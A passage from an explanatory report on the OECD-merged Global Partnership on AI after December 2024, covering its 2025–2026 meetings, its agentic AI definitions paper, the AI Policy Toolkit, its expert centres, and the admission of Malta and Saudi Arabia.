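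By the end of 2024, the merged GPAI had a Council that could meet under the planned chair and agree a text by consensus among 44 countries and the EU. The centres had taken part as the founding document intended, and the two groups of experts had begun to work together. The work programme meant to direct this activity was still an unfinished draft, which ministers heard only in outline, and the record contains nothing about money.

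It is harder to tell whether members met on an equal footing in practice. Serbia chaired the meeting and India was among the opening speakers, although neither belongs to the OECD. But the record covers the whole discussion in about two pages and attributes most opinions to "delegations" or "several delegations". It shows one side prevailing over another only on UNESCO, and does not show which side the countries outside the OECD were on or whether they were split.

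## How the arrangement has worked since Belgrade

### What became of the 2025 work plan

GPAI does not appear to have published its 2025 work plan or the date on which the Plenary approved it. The closest public substitute is the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), a note that the Slovak government sent to other EU governments in May 2025 about a GPAI summit planned for that November. It names two GPAI projects. One is Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), which the Tokyo centre had presented in Belgrade. The other is the AI Incidents Monitor, a database of press reports about harm from AI, which the OECD was already running in 2024.

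The planned sessions also covered computing power, investment, open-source AI, agriculture and jobs. The ministers had listed agriculture and jobs in the Belgrade Declaration, and Cormann had spoken in Belgrade about investment and computing power. But the conference programme gives only a rough idea of the work plan.

Of the three proposals that experts discussed in November 2024, the one on agentic AI has the clearest result. It led to the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a 34-page paper published on 13 February 2026. The paper distinguishes two terms that companies often use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy to reach a goal. Agentic AI usually means several agents that divide a task and work on it together over a long period, with little supervision.

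According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a report on the marketing news site PPC Land, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD wrote the paper. They reviewed 18 sources and found that all 18 defined agents by their objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data. They also describe four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system can only make recommendations. At the second, it acts if a human approves, at the third it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involved.

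The original proposal called for an analysis of benefits and risks and a framework for classifying agentic systems, but the paper mostly compares definitions and leaves a fuller classification to later work. The paper took 15 months to appear. In that time, as PPC Land notes, Amazon and other companies released agents that manage advertising campaigns.

The drafting of the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* followed the founding document fairly closely. OECD staff wrote the text, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject. The Plenary discussed the paper in November 2025, and 16 governments sent comments, including Brazil and Singapore, which are not OECD members. The paper credits one of the OECD's expert groups with developing it, presumably as advisers to the staff.

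The proposal on red lines in high-risk industries appears neither in the Slovak programme nor in the priorities ministers named for 2026. The proposal on safety by design may have continued in another form. It was to include a collection of tools and good practices, and one of the 2026 priorities is to add tools to an existing OECD catalogue.

### Who approves the papers

The Plenary held its fourth meeting in November 2025. It had met three times in the year after its first session, one more than required. In June 2025 delegates discussed chapters on agriculture, health and mobility from an OECD progress report on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI. The OECD was writing the report under an agreement with the European Commission. Governments outside the EU, such as those of Argentina and Singapore, could therefore comment on a study of how the EU was carrying out its own plan, which is a sign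 of how far the OECD's existing commitments had become part of GPAI's work.

It is less clear whether the Plenary approves such papers, as the founding document requires for GPAI's reports, or only discusses them. The published accounts of the agentic AI paper and the EU report mention presentation and comments, but not who gave final approval. The agentic AI paper's reference code is DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/18/FINAL, where DPC stands for the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. This suggests that the OECD files GPAI's documents under that committee, but it does not prove who voted on the paper.

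The Digital Policy Committee and the OECD's committee on industry approved and declassified another OECD paper on 20 November 2025, bypassing GPAI. The paper's document code does not include GPAI, so the approval broke none of the partnership's rules. But the six countries from outside the OECD had no vote in the Digital Policy Committee before the merger. Their equal footing means less if important AI papers go through that committee instead of the Plenary, though one approval note is not enough to tell how often that happens.

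### Paris, Bratislava and New Delhi

GPAI's ministers may have met again two months after Belgrade. *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, a report on the Romanian business site Outsourcing Today, describes a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris on 9 February 2025, hosted by France, Serbia and the Slovak Republic. Macron, Trudeau and Cormann presented the conclusions. Ivan, Romania's economy minister, attended although his country belonged to neither GPAI nor the OECD. He called the meeting "another important step" towards Romania's main goal of joining the OECD.

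The report relies on the minister's own account, and the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* has no entry for Paris. But that page lists only declarations, so a meeting that adopted none would not appear there. The Belgrade Council had chosen Bratislava for its next meeting, and France was hosting the international AI Action Summit in Paris that week. The Paris meeting was therefore probably an extra gathering, not a formal session of the Council.

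The plans for Bratislava were much more definite. According to the Slovak note, the Council would meet during a summit on 25 and 26 November 2025 and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", which would welcome GPAI's recent work and set directions for 2026. Serbia and the Slovak Republic were to prepare the meeting together. VOI's *Indonesia Explores Cooperation with Slovakia to Build AI Governance* (2025) reports that Indonesia, which was applying to join the OECD, was invited.

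On those dates, Bratislava hosted a different event, the BratislavAI Forum. The Slovak Education Ministry and the OECD ran it from 24 to 26 November, according to *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (Ščepánová, 2025), a report for the Slovak public broadcaster. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists its three parts as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. Cormann attended, and ministers or officials came from nearly 40 countries, according to *Drucker* (2025), a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. None of these reports mentions GPAI.

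The Council almost certainly did not meet in Bratislava. The OECD's list has no declaration later than Belgrade's, and none of the three reporters mentioned a Council meeting, though they could all have overlooked one held on the side. When ministers met in New Delhi three months later, the co-chairs' statement also referred to the Belgrade Declaration as GPAI's guide and did not mention one from Bratislava. Neither GPAI nor the Slovak government appears to have explained the change. The Slovak investment ministry had announced the Council meeting in Belgrade, but the education ministry ran the forum, so the government may have changed its plans. The Council may also have been dropped because of a failure to agree on a text, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

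The next Council on record met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea chaired it, according to the co-chairs' summary statement (GPAI (2026)). DigitalToday (2026), a Korean news site, also reported the meeting, citing South Korea's science ministry. Business at OECD, an employers' group, confirms in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that it spoke there. These two outside accounts establish that the Council met, but both depend on participants and neither assesses what the Council achieved.

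The Council normally adopts a declaration, but the New Delhi meeting produced only the co-chairs' statement. A declaration needs every member's consent, whereas chairs can publish a summary on their own authority. A summary is easier to produce but leaves less evidence of what governments agreed to. The statement praises GPAI's "accomplishments" and the "success" of the merger, and records no disagreement.

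Singapore's role is better evidence that the merger has worked as promised. India and Serbia, which led GPAI in 2024 and 2025, gained the chair under the old rules. Singapore is the first non-OECD country to gain it under the new rules, which require consensus. In both 2025 and 2026, one OECD country and one non-OECD country have shared the chair, although non-OECD countries make up less than a fifth of the membership.

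### The priorities for 2026 and the AI Policy Toolkit

The Bratislava Declaration was supposed to guide the 2026 programme before the year began. Instead, ministers named their priorities seven weeks into it. The co-chairs' statement lists six "key projects":

- tracking more public policies in the OECD's database, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
- making the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process easier to use and persuading more organisations to take part
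- continuing to analyse new developments, including agentic AI
- adding open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- developing an AI Policy Toolkit with countries and organisations beyond GPAI's membership
- studying how AI is changing agriculture and other important sectors

The Hiroshima AI Process is a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under its reporting framework, these developers publish accounts of how they manage risks. The framework, the database and the catalogue are all part of the OECD's AI website, so half of the list extends tools that the OECD already ran. Wyckoff had predicted in his Brookings commentary that GPAI's work would feed into the OECD's. On this evidence, much of GPAI's programme also now consists of OECD work.

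Some of the work has moved forward. The OECD had a second version of the reporting framework in use by late 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* introduced the first submissions, and its later *Governing agentic AI* covered how organisations control their agents. Investment also stayed on the agenda. On 11 June 2026 the Project Liberty Institute (2026) told the OECD and GPAI about its work with more than 200 investors on responsible AI.

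The AI Policy Toolkit is the easiest project to trace from announcement to release. Cormann announced it in Belgrade in December 2024. Participants at a workshop in Tokyo the following May proposed further work on an "AI Policy Toolkit for Developing Countries", and ministers in New Delhi still described it as under development. The OECD has since released a first version under GPAI, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. The toolkit helps officials identify priorities and search for examples of what other governments have done, without prescribing a policy. The search matches meaning as well as exact words, so users can describe what they need in ordinary language.

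The OECD interviewed likely users and held workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. It concluded that national circumstances strongly affect which policies will work, but that countries need to cooperate on problems such as the risks of advanced AI and the poor representation of many languages. Digital Watch names six governments as contributors, all OECD members: Costa Rica, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The EU and two development institutions also contributed. The list may be incomplete, but it includes none of GPAI's non-OECD members, for whom such a toolkit should be most useful. There is no public evidence yet that a government has changed a policy because of the toolkit.

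### The centres and their projects

By mid-2025, the three Expert Support Centres had become the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, with their locations and national funding unchanged. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* now describes four activities, adding an innovation workshop to the lab, incubator and academy mentioned in the founding document. In the workshop, experts and governments work together on a practical problem. The lab runs experiments, the incubator helps promising projects expand, and the academy produces training material.

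The Tokyo workshop of 28 and 29 May 2025 is the best-documented example. More than 170 people attended, including officials from many Southeast Asian countries, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), which the Tokyo centre helped to produce. They split into groups to discuss developing countries, open-source AI, compatibility between national rules, and AI for different languages and cultures.

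The group on languages discussed how AI models neglect less widely used languages because the training data contains too little of them. It suggested building open datasets that represent more languages. In 2026 this idea became "Multilingual and multicultural AI", a GPAI Associated Project, which is the label for work that the centres do outside the programme the Plenary approves. The project brings together communities, cultural experts, governments and researchers to develop datasets and models. It began less than a year after the workshop, but the centres have not yet published a dataset or model on the project's page.

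The student communities project is older, having begun in 2021 under GPAI's working group on the future of work, and now involves all three centres. Montreal runs a simulation called SimuvAction, Paris runs a competition called the AI Grand Challenge, and Tokyo runs student-led field research. Students from three continents also meet online and at GPAI events to share research and write reports, policy briefs or software together. The old GPAI's experts did this kind of practical work, and the merger allows it to continue.

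According to the OECD page, the centres are supporting nine Associated Projects in 2026, but the page describes only seven, under "Highlights". One of these pairs teams building responsible AI with expert mentors and advertised for its third group in 2025. Most of the others concern data sharing or the use of AI at work. The page lists the projects under a "2026 Work Plan". If this is the Plenary's plan, the separation between official and associated work has weakened, but it could equally be the centres' own plan.

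Nearly all of this information comes from the OECD or the centres themselves. An outside source, the Council of Europe's *Lisbon Forum 2025 concludes after two days of exchanges* (2025), lists the GPAI Expert Community among the partners that ran workshops at a conference with 250 participants. This confirms that the community is active but doesn't show whether anyone uses its tools.

### How many experts?

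The OECD described the expert community as having over 400 experts in a November 2024 leaflet and now says it has over 500. The centres' page gives the figure as "240+". No published explanation accounts for the difference.

Part of that page is out of date, since it still lists 44 GPAI member countries instead of 46. But age alone cannot explain its lower figure of 240 experts, because the community already had over 400 when GPAI had 44 members. Most likely, the 240 includes only people who work with the centres, while the larger figures include everyone in the merged networks. None of the figures measures how many experts take an active part.

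### Malta and Saudi Arabia

Malta and Saudi Arabia became the first new members of the merged GPAI in February 2026. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI and pay the annual fee. It must also show that it plays a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and internationally, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Existing members receive each country's application form as submitted. They can invite the country to take part in meetings while they consider its application, which may be why Saudi Arabia could comment on the agentic AI paper before joining.

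The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) leads Saudi Arabia's participation, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said the country was the first Arab member and had submitted over 60 policies to the OECD's database, the third-highest number in the world. In 2024, SDAIA also signed an agreement with the OECD to monitor AI incidents in the Middle East, a region with little data on them.

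This is reasonable evidence of international engagement and technical capacity, but it does not address the condition on human rights, where Saudi Arabia's case is weakest. Human rights organisations have long criticised the kingdom for imprisoning people over peaceful criticism of the government. Admission requires consensus, so no member blocked the application, but GPAI has not published an assessment of how either country met the conditions.

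The choice of members also does not fit well with the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, in which GPAI's ministers committed themselves to a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income, and no low- or middle-income country has joined since the merger. The two countries do make the membership more diverse, raising the number of non-OECD members from six to eight and their share of the total from about 14% to 17%. But the total of 46 is far below the 65 that Indian officials had predicted for early 2025.

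New members must also "sustain" the conditions after they join, but without an expulsion procedure GPAI has no obvious way to enforce this.
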